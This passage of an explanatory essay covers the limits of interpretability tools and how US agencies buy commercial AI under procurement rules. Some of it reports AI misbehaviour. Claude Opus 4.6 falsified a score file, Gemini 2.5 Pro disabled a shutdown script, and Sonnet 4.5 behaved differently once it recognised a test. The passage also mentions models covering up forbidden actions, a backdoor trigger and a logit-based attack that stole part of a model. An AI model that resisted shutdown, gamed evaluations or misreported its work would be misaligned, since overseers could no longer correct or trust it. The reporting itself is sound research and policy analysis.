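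Another experiment, which tested longer behaviour, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections if someone interrupted it and asked for them. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted. On transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug, its average dishonesty score, where 1 is the worst, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 lens directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but the same removal did not change the model's score of 0.25 from before this training. On a second test, the removal reversed only part of the improvement.

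Simple recall depends much less on these directions than multi-step reasoning does. When the researchers removed the most active ones throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but its ability to reason in several steps fell almost to zero. In the experiment on France, however, changing one direction changed the capital Claude gave. Both results are possible if the model has another route to the capital, which still works after a removal but must compete with the new signal that a swap adds.

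The lens never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, although variance is not the same as importance. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the basic version covers only concepts that the model's vocabulary expresses as a single token.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report another fault: some token positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, fits a separate matrix to each group, and gives little or no weight to groups that produce bad readings. It finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

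Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced some of Anthropic's findings on an open-weight model, as reported in commentaries that Anthropic invited (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* agrees that the lens finds something significant, but warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations made after seeing the results.

### Why a complete explanation is so difficult

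A large model has too many parts for people to examine. VPD's decomposition used about one piece for every 2,800 weights. At that rate, Kimi K3 would have a billion pieces, and a person would need 1,900 years to spend a minute on each. Larger matrices allow larger pieces, so there might be fewer, but software would still have to describe nearly all the pieces.

Explanations also take a long time to work out. Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand an attribution graph for a prompt of only tens of words. A reply of 1,000 tokens involves 1,000 predictions, so at two hours each, explaining them all would take one person about a year of full-time work. The behaviour of models that act as agents is even harder to trace, because they also use tools and respond to the results.

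Explanations also leave out some of a model's behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, for example, break a layer's activations into features but miss some of the information the model uses to predict text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that a model with one of the best autoencoders of the time inserted into its residual stream usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. That estimate was for a single layer, and tracing a computation through the model requires autoencoders at several.

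According to Bushnaq, the way researchers report their results hides this problem. As with VPD, the rise in loss understates the damage, because going from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and was disappointed. The team had expected classifiers built from a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary classifiers, but they mostly did not (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning. The team had made autoencoders more accurate at reproducing activations, but had no way to tell how accurate they needed to be.

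The team still considers autoencoders useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as a signal for whether the model knows facts about a person. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team recommends collecting examples of it instead. Anthropic also still uses autoencoders, and in *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) call them a valuable tool.

Another weak point is that lens readings are single words, which can be ambiguous. While Claude Opus 4.6 was falsifying a score file during a pre-release audit, the lens listed "manipulation" and "realistic". Anthropic takes "realistic" as a likely sign that the model intended to make the false data look plausible. The word fits that reading, but it could also describe the data rather than the model's intention.

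Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Both copies received higher rewards for more accurate reconstructions. During the audit of Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so.

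This training rewards reconstruction, not truth, so a description could contain false details that help reconstruction or don't hurt it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay critical of such tools, argues that the describing model can invent the thoughts an investigator is looking for, and that nobody can trace a description back to the part of the activation that caused it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods. That is the right response for important cases, but it would be slow for every description.

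Finally, companies replace their models faster than researchers can explain them. The Jacobian lens paper, published in July 2026, reports most of its results on Sonnet 4.5. By December, Anthropic was describing new difficulties with Claude Mythos 5.2. Researchers can recalculate a lens or retrain an autoencoder for a new model, but a catalogue of one model's neurons or weights is of little use for a separately trained one.

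### Two laboratories change course

These difficulties have changed what the largest laboratories try to do. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the Google DeepMind team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, tries the simplest methods first, and measures progress on tasks with a clear outcome.

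The team's main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in safety tests, but it was also good at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction for "this is a test" by taking the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Directions from sparse autoencoders had not worked better than the one from this single pair of prompts. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from 2025, Nanda uses the case to argue that a simple method can do better than complex ones.

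The 8% figure may partly reflect side effects of subtracting a direction. The Google DeepMind team acknowledges that it is hard to confirm that suppressing the model's awareness of a test caused a change in behaviour. Still, the original 0% result was clearly not a reliable guide to how the model would act elsewhere.

Sometimes the researchers didn't need to look inside the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that allowing shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

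That approach works only while a model writes down the reasoning that matters. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's team has also changed its priorities. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. If people can learn less from what models write, they have more need of tools that read activations.

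The team's main goal had been to break models into understandable components and describe how those components produce behaviour. According to Lindsey, the team now gives more weight to work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Some of that work investigates why Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

Neither laboratory has shown that complete explanations are impossible. The Google DeepMind team says it can't rule out that reverse-engineering would succeed with more time and investment. Its argument is about where an additional researcher would do the most good, which depends partly on how soon very powerful AI arrives. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially within the next two to five.

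### The case for continuing

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that short-term tasks will push out research aimed at understanding models. Looking inside a model takes more effort than working with its inputs and outputs, so a project that must beat easier methods on a benchmark may fail even if it teaches researchers a lot about the model. Researchers will then continue only the work that improved benchmark scores.

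Developers also have a practical reason to want a complete account. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, points out that they can currently find jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, only by trying prompts until one works. Looking inside the model might let them block all jailbreaks systematically and determine what dangerous knowledge it has, which they can't do with a tool that explains one prompt at a time.

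Goodfire's researchers think the goal is closer than the laboratories believe. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with about 35 billion weights, without first translating it into artificial features. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in its experts on each run, the loss rose by 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the rest.

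AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was switched off, simulating its strong activations from the description undid 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection, which is hard to do from a description that is merely plausible.

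The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks because random text is easy to rule out. A description of only "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from most random text, but not from passages about Utah. The 73% figure comes from a harder test, but it concerns strong activations, where neurons are easiest to describe. A 2.9% rise in loss may also reflect a larger drop in ability, for the reason Bushnaq gives.

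Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* draws a bolder conclusion from related work at Goodfire. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, another open-weight model, treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these halves had one main function, around 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

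Cammarata attributes part of the difference to better tools and newer model designs. He also thinks researchers were wrong to explain confusing neurons by superposition. In his view, neurons mostly add meanings related to those they already have. One neuron responded to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last examples would think the neuron responded to two unrelated things.

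Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job rather than two. He reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3, but leaves the details to a later paper. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside the laboratories can tell whether Goodfire's methods work on models whose designs are secret, although some of the methods probably would.

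Even if nearly every neuron has a clear job, that doesn't show where facts are stored. A description of a Colorado neuron covers when it becomes active, but not which facts about Colorado its output helps to retrieve or how it combines with thousands of other neurons. Google DeepMind ran into this problem in its study of athletes, even though it found a readable baseball neuron. The descriptions also cover only feed-forward neurons, while some facts depend on attention.

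### Does nobody understand these models?

A large language model's developers know its design and can inspect every weight and activation. But they lack an account of how it works that is short enough for a person to follow and accurate enough to predict what the model will do. Anthropic writes of these models on its research site that "nobody really knows how they work internally", which is too strong if it means that the process is hidden from developers.

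How much anyone can learn about a deployed model depends on the question. The answers below assume full access to its weights and activations.

| Question | Can researchers answer it now? |
|---|---|
| What calculation produced this output? | Yes, exactly, but as billions of operations on numbers |
| Is the model using a certain concept here? | Often, if the concept is a single token and swapping it changes the answer |
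| Which steps led to this short answer? | Sometimes; attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried |
| Did the model treat a test as a test? | Several methods have detected this, but none can rule it out |
| Why did it take a harmful action? | Partly, through an investigation that combines several methods |
| Can it state a particular fact? | Yes, if it does so when asked; a failure doesn't show that the fact is missing |
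| Which weights hold that fact? | Not reliably |
| What does it know, in full? | No |
| How will it act in every new situation? | No |

Positive findings are generally more reliable than negative ones. If replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the number of legs from 8 to 6, the model was using something close to those concepts. But if the lens doesn't list "test", the model may still represent the idea as a longer phrase, in an early layer, or in the large part of its activity that the lens doesn't cover.

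For the same reason, researchers can show that a model has a piece of dangerous knowledge but can't show that it has none. They can ask it many questions, read its activations and try retraining it, and each test that finds nothing makes the knowledge less likely to be there. None of these tests produces a list of everything in the weights, so the result depends on what the researchers thought to look for.

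## Why governments see little of the commercial models they use

Suppose an analyst at a US federal agency asks a commercial chatbot for the simplified acquisition threshold, the amount below which agencies can use quicker buying procedures. The chatbot answers $250,000, which was correct until 1 October 2025, when the threshold rose to $350,000. The model may never have learned the new figure, or it may have stored both and returned the old one. Alternatively, the chatbot may have searched the web and copied an outdated page. The analyst wants to know which happened and whether other answers have the same problem.

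How much she can find out depends on her access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, contrast black-box access, where a user can only send inputs and see outputs, with white-box access to the weights and activations. They also describe "outside-the-box" access to material about the model, such as its training data, its documentation and the developer's own test results. For the wrong threshold, the levels of access would work out like this:

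| Access | What she can check | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether the answer changes when she rewords the question, repeats it or pastes in the new rule | Whether the error came from the weights or from the software around the model |
| Token probabilities as well | Whether the new figure was a close second | Why the old figure came out ahead |
| Open weights | Which activations affect the answer, what further training brings back, and whether the same copy still gives the same answer next year | Which text taught the model the old figure, and which weights hold it |
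| The vendor's help | Hidden instructions, search logs, which model answered, and what the training data contained | Whether the vendor has told her everything |

Calderon and colleagues used only the outputs of commercial models to distinguish facts the models had stored from facts they could recall. The analyst could switch off web search, if the product allows it, quote the passage of the regulation that leads up to the threshold, and let the model continue. If it writes $350,000, it probably has stored the new figure but failed to recall it. Token probabilities would add detail. A probability of 55% for "250" and 40% for "350" would suggest that the model nearly recalled the new figure, while 99% and 0.1% would suggest that the figure is missing or very hard to reach.

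Casper and colleagues argue that this is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who has the weights can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, and can fine-tune the model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. These methods matter most for rare or hidden behaviour. For example, one of Goel and colleagues' models showed its planted persona only after a particular three-digit code. A tester who tried 1,000 random codes would have a 63% chance of hitting the right one, but only if she already knew that the trigger was a three-digit code and knew the exact sentence it appeared in.

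The vendor's records would probably help the analyst explain the wrong threshold more than the weights would. If a log recorded that the chatbot had opened a page from 2024 and copied the number, she would have her explanation without any interpretability research.

### Buying on ordinary customers' terms

US agencies usually buy commercial AI under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchases. James Goodwin and Arvind Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform describe its effects in *FAR from the APA*, published in Notice & Comment. Part 12 stems from a 1994 law meant to make the government buy more like a business. Agencies must look for suitable commercial products and buy them where they exist, and they largely accept the terms other customers get. An agency can ask for more, but the seller doesn't have to agree.

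Under the usual rules for commercial products, the government typically gets only the rights in the vendor's standard licence, as far as federal law allows, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Ordinary customers of a closed model don't get its weights or training data, so Part 12 gives an agency little basis for demanding them.

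Goodwin and Salem's main example is SweetREX, a tool that runs mostly on Google's Gemini. The Department of Government Efficiency used it to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations, and staff who disagreed with its recommendations had to justify their disagreement in writing. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), an agency may not base a regulation on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. Goodwin and Salem argue that an agency can't rule out such factors if it doesn't know how the model was trained. They conclude that agencies generally cannot buy a model under Part 12, use it to write regulations and still comply with the APA.

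That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Training data would show that a model was trained on prejudiced text, as nearly every large model is, but not whether the text influenced a particular recommendation. Courts have also avoided probing human officials' thinking and have looked at the agency's process instead. An agency whose staff check each recommendation and write their own reasons might be able to defend a regulation without the training data. The reported practice with SweetREX is to treat the model's recommendation as correct unless someone objects, which makes such a defence harder.

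Goodwin and Salem propose that agencies instead use Part 15, under which they negotiate terms for each purchase and could ask for audit rights and information about training. This takes longer, and vendors don't have to accept the terms. A company with many other customers may prefer to lose the sale.

### What vendors have to disclose

Two recent White House documents address disclosure, mainly to prevent political bias. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, directs agencies to buy only language models that meet two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Vendors can document any ideological judgments in a model by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's question), its specifications or its evaluations. The order also directs officials, where practicable, to avoid requiring vendors to disclose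 specific model weights.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for agencies, followed with memo M-26-04 in December 2025. At a minimum, agencies must obtain a policy on acceptable use, a card describing the model, system or data, instructions for users and a way to report bad outputs. They can ask for more where they need it, and Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) mentions results of bias evaluations, benchmark scores for honesty or accuracy, and controls a company has added to another developer's model to change its outputs. The memo does not require vendors to hand over model weights.

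Information about added controls could help the analyst, because a reseller's instructions might have caused the wrong answer she got. A model card would help less, because even if it reports 92% accuracy on general questions, she still doesn't know how often the model gets procurement thresholds right.

Lawfare, a publication on national security law, objects to the memo's requirement that models be truthful. It argues that language models reflect patterns in their training text and have no mechanism for determining what is true. This overstates the problem, since current products can search for documents and compare them with a draft answer. But the requirement does have a gap, because an agency can't enforce truthfulness unless it specifies which questions the model must answer, how often it may be wrong and who decides.

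### The GSA clause, from draft to contract

OMB's memos bind agencies, and their requirements apply to a vendor only if an agency writes them into a contract. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that agencies across the government use, drafted a standard clause for this purpose, GSAR 552.239-7001.

In March 2026, GSA released a draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, that covered any contract for AI capabilities. It would have required contractors to supply, on request, existing documents on a system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters", its known biases, and the methods used to test it. But it left the vendor as owner of the base model and did not require the weights.

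GSA published a narrower draft in June. It applied only when a language model would process government data, and exempted models embedded in common products such as word processors. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the draft expressly freed contractors from disclosing proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets.

The final clause took effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which departs from the agency's published regulation and stays in force until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, on the news site FedScoop). According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, another Wiley Rein alert, the clause covers purchases of chatbots, agents and similar products in which a language model is a material feature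 and handles government data. It now covers document and productivity tools, but not a contractor's internal use of AI.

Zava (2026) reviews the final clause from a buyer's point of view in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. The table compares the final clause with the March draft on the parts most relevant to the analyst.

| Subject | March draft | In force since 19 October |
|---|---|---|
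| Steps behind an answer | The contractor summarises them, gives reasons for the choice of model and links to all sources | The contractor summarises the steps, model choices and sources that the system records |
| The agency's own tests | The contractor must provide tools for running them | The contractor must make best efforts to provide tools |
| Replacement of a model | Reasonable efforts to give access to both versions for 30 days (15 for minor versions) | The same, with weaker duties if another company retires the model |
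| Harmful changes | Notice within seven days of identifying one | Notice within seven days of identifying one |
| Suspension by the government | Until the contractor resolves performance problems | At any time |

The record of steps is the most useful part for explaining a single mistake. If the chatbot searched the web before it answered $250,000, the analyst's agency should be able to see which page it used. But the duty covers only functions that the system performs and records. If a product can't yet produce such a summary when the agency signs the contract, the contractor can promise best efforts to develop one and offer a stopgap.

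The clause also describes this summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". Claude's false account of how it did addition shows why this warning is right. A list of opened web pages is more reliable, because ordinary software can record it without relying on the model's account.

### What an agency can learn from its own tests

The right to run tests depends less on the vendor's cooperation. An agency can test the product as its staff use it, including the system prompt, search tool and filters. The March draft treated the agency's test questions as government data, which vendors could not use for training, and did not require the agency to reveal them. Secrecy matters because a model trained on the questions can pass the test without being any better at the job.

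Testing covers only a sample of the questions a model will face. Suppose the agency asks 1,000 procurement questions and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 0.3%, this would happen about 5% of the time, so the agency can't confidently claim a lower rate. At 100,000 similar questions a month, a 0.3% error rate would mean 300 wrong answers. This reasoning holds only if the test questions resemble the real ones and the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did behave differently when it recognised one.

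An agency can use notices of changes to decide when to test again. The seven days start when the contractor identifies a harmful change, as Zava points out, so the notice is not advance warning. If a vendor updates a model on 1 March and discovers on 20 March that it has become less truthful, the agency may not hear about it until 27 March. The analyst could have relied on the weaker version for almost four weeks. The duty also covers only material changes, so the contractor would probably not have to report an update that made a few answers about procurement worse.

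A reseller often can't control when a model is retired. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. When another company controls the retirement, the clause gives the contractor five business days to tell the agency, which in this case could have left the agency only 54 days. The contractor then has to make best efforts to provide access to the successor as soon as it is available. After the switch, the agency has to repeat its tests.

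### Objections from vendors and critics

Many of the vendors' objections were about who can vouch for a model. The company that sells to an agency often uses another company's model, which may run in a third company's data centre. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, an analysis of the March draft, gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would have had to vouch for the AI developer's compliance with every provision, although its only agreement with that developer was click-through terms it couldn't negotiate.

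The June draft divided the duties among four types of company, but the industry still objected. GSA received more than 75 comments, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir, which sells data platforms that can run other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia, by contrast, argued that the draft would put duties on publishers of open models who never see government data and have no contract with the government, and so would exclude their models from federal work.

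The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that contractors who merely operate a model can't guarantee its neutrality or make its developer disclose intermediate steps. BSA, a software trade group, warned that the clause would limit agencies' access to the most advanced products.

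These companies have an interest in lighter duties, but they are right that a reseller can't hand over a log it never receives. GSA responded by passing the duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data, and by asking the main contractor to make its best efforts to vet them. This makes the clause more workable but leaves the analyst with less certainty. If the model's developer refuses to share something with the reseller, the reseller may meet its obligations and still be unable to explain the model's answer.

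Civil-liberties groups and academics were more concerned about political pressure. GSA removed most of the language on "unbiased AI principles", though contractors must still supply documents about them on request. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026). Agencies can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but said she didn't know exactly what this phrase meant. An agency with vague criteria and the power to suspend a model at any time could use its tests to pressure a vendor, regardless of how accurate the model proved.

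### Why vendors keep their weights private

A closed model's weights are nearly the whole product. They are very expensive to train but easy to copy. At 16 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Someone who stole it could run it without paying and fine-tune it to remove its refusals. A vendor that gave copies to dozens of agencies would have to trust the security of each one.

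Even token probabilities can reveal part of a model, because the scores behind them come from the unembedding matrix W. If the width is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each list of 100,000 scores is a combination of the same 4,096 columns of W. Someone who collects lists from enough prompts will find at most 4,096 that are linearly independent, which reveals the width. The lists also reveal W, except for an unknown change of coordinates. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to extract the matrix from two small OpenAI models for less than $20. The public interface they used didn't return complete lists of scores, but it let users adjust individual scores and see some of the resulting probabilities. The method didn't reveal the feed-forward or attention weights, but the result gives vendors a reason to restrict even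 this level of access.

Secrecy also protects vendors from embarrassment and customers' complaints, and buyers can't easily tell which motive a vendor has. In July 2026 more than 230 companies signed a letter defending open-weight models. The signatories, including OpenAI and Google, which also sell closed models, warned that such models are not inherently safe and can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

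Auditors can inspect a model while its weights stay with the developer. Casper and colleagues suggest letting them run white-box methods through a controlled interface or at the developer's own site. An agency could ask for activations on chosen prompts or for the results of a fine-tuning test. The vendor would still have to prepare the interface, and someone would have to check that it ran the same model the agency uses.

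### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known conflict between the US government and an AI vendor in 2026 was about how the government could use a model, not how much of it the government could see. The Department of Defense had reportedly given Anthropic an ultimatum to allow its model to be used for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The administration then ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

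Anthropic challenged the order in court, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked it. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's separate designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. Both rulings were preliminary and left the main legal questions open.

GSA's March draft used language similar to the Pentagon's demand. It gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred a system from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. But it specified that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. Much of a model's tendency to refuse comes from training and is therefore in the weights, so a model might still have refused requests even if its vendor had dropped every written restriction. The June draft limited the licence to the purposes in each contract.

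An agency that wins such a dispute can use the model more widely, but it doesn't learn why the model refuses some requests or whether it would carry out others reliably. The order to stop using Anthropic's products also shows how much an agency depends on its supplier when it has no copy of the model to use instead.

### Relying on outside reviewers

An agency that can't inspect a model could rely on a reviewer who has seen more of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed one of Anthropic's risk assessments in October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling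 out misalignment".

METR believed that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples left out of the published version. Readers who can't see those examples can't judge whether METR weighed them correctly. But without the review, an agency would have had only Anthropic's report and the more favourable public evidence. Giving an outside reviewer access is therefore useful even if the buyer never sees the material, provided the reviewer can publish an unfavourable conclusion.

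METR's review also had a different purpose from a procurement check. It dealt with catastrophic risks across a company's models, so the analyst can't use it to learn whether a chatbot gives correct thresholds. Federal reviews are also limited in scope. In August, White House officials said the government would review closed models for security risks but not open ones, although this could change, Will reported.

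### Running a model on the government's own computers

An agency can avoid many of these restrictions by downloading an open-weight model and running it itself. The agency can then read the activations, fine-tune the model and keep its data in-house. No vendor can retire the model or change it without notice. If the analyst saves the prompt, the settings and any retrieved documents, she can reproduce last year's wrong answer and test corrections. Her agency can also use the ancestry tests described earlier to check where the model came from.

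In July 2025 the British government announced a fellowship programme, with a $1 million grant from Meta to the Alan Turing Institute, to place AI specialists in government. The fellows were to build tools with open models such as Meta's Llama, including tools for high-security work where sending data to an outside service would be a problem. Such work is one reason a government might want its own copy of a model, but the announcement is not evidence that the tools work as well as commercial ones.

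The costs depend heavily on the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory because OpenAI stores most of its weights at about 4 bits each. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, or at least 18 such processors, plus more memory to handle prompts. The agency also has to secure and update the system and employ people who can run it.

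The strongest closed models are still some months ahead of the best open-weight ones, and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The gap may not matter for summarising documents, but it could for finding flaws in software. Chinese origin is a separate concern because a model could contain planted behaviour. Running the model offline stops it from sending data abroad but does not remove such behaviour, and no current method can show that a model has none.

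GSA's final clause distinguishes "fully open" models, whose architecture, weights, code and training data are all public, from "open-weight" models, whose weights are public but whose training code and data are not. Contractors don't have to pass the clause's rules on foreign control down to the suppliers of fully open models, but this exception doesn't cover models that are only open-weight, as Will notes. The distinction makes some technical sense, because the analyst could search a fully open model's training text for the old and new thresholds, but could only test what an open-weight model had learned from its training text. Public training data doesn't guarantee safety, though, because someone would still have to find the harmful examples among trillions of tokens.

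### British and European disclosure rules

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly. A record describes what the tool is for, how staff use it, what kind of model it contains and what the risks are. This helps citizens find out that a department uses a model, but the department can't publish details that the vendor hasn't given it.

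The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform businesses that build on the model about its abilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training content. Some of the documentation duties don't apply to free and open models unless they pose a systemic risk. To evaluate a model, the European Commission can also demand access to it through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code. This power goes beyond anything in the GSA clause, but it belongs to the regulator, so a ministry that buys a chatbot doesn't gain the right to inspect its weights.

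### What more access would fix

Better contracts could solve many of an agency's everyday problems. The analyst needs to know which model produced an answer and what instructions and documents it was given. A vendor can record this without revealing the model's weights, and a court reviewing the agency's decision could use the same records. Longer notice of model changes would let the agency repeat its tests before staff depend on a new version. The obstacles to both are contractual, and the GSA clause has removed some of them.

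White-box access would let auditors run tests that questioning a model cannot replace. They could retrain a model to see whether supposedly deleted knowledge comes back, or use gradients to look for inputs that defeat its safeguards. They could also suppress a model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic's researchers did with Sonnet 4.5, and see whether it behaves worse. For closed models, the main obstacles to this access are the vendors' commercial interests, the risk of theft and purchasing rules that give agencies little leverage. Supervised access could reduce the risk of theft, but an agency would need experts to use it.

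The remaining obstacles are scientific. Google DeepMind's researchers had full access to the model in their study of athletes and still could not explain how it looked up facts about them. Anthropic has full access to its own models, yet METR found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. An agency with the same access could not expect to get a complete list of what a model knows, or proof that it will never behave in a certain way.

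The analyst can deal with the wrong threshold without such a list by putting the current regulation into the prompt and checking the number in the answer against it. This works because she has a trusted source for the correct figure. An agency has no such check when it uses a model to judge something that nobody can look up, such as which regulations to repeal, so its staff have to evaluate the reasons for each recommendation themselves.
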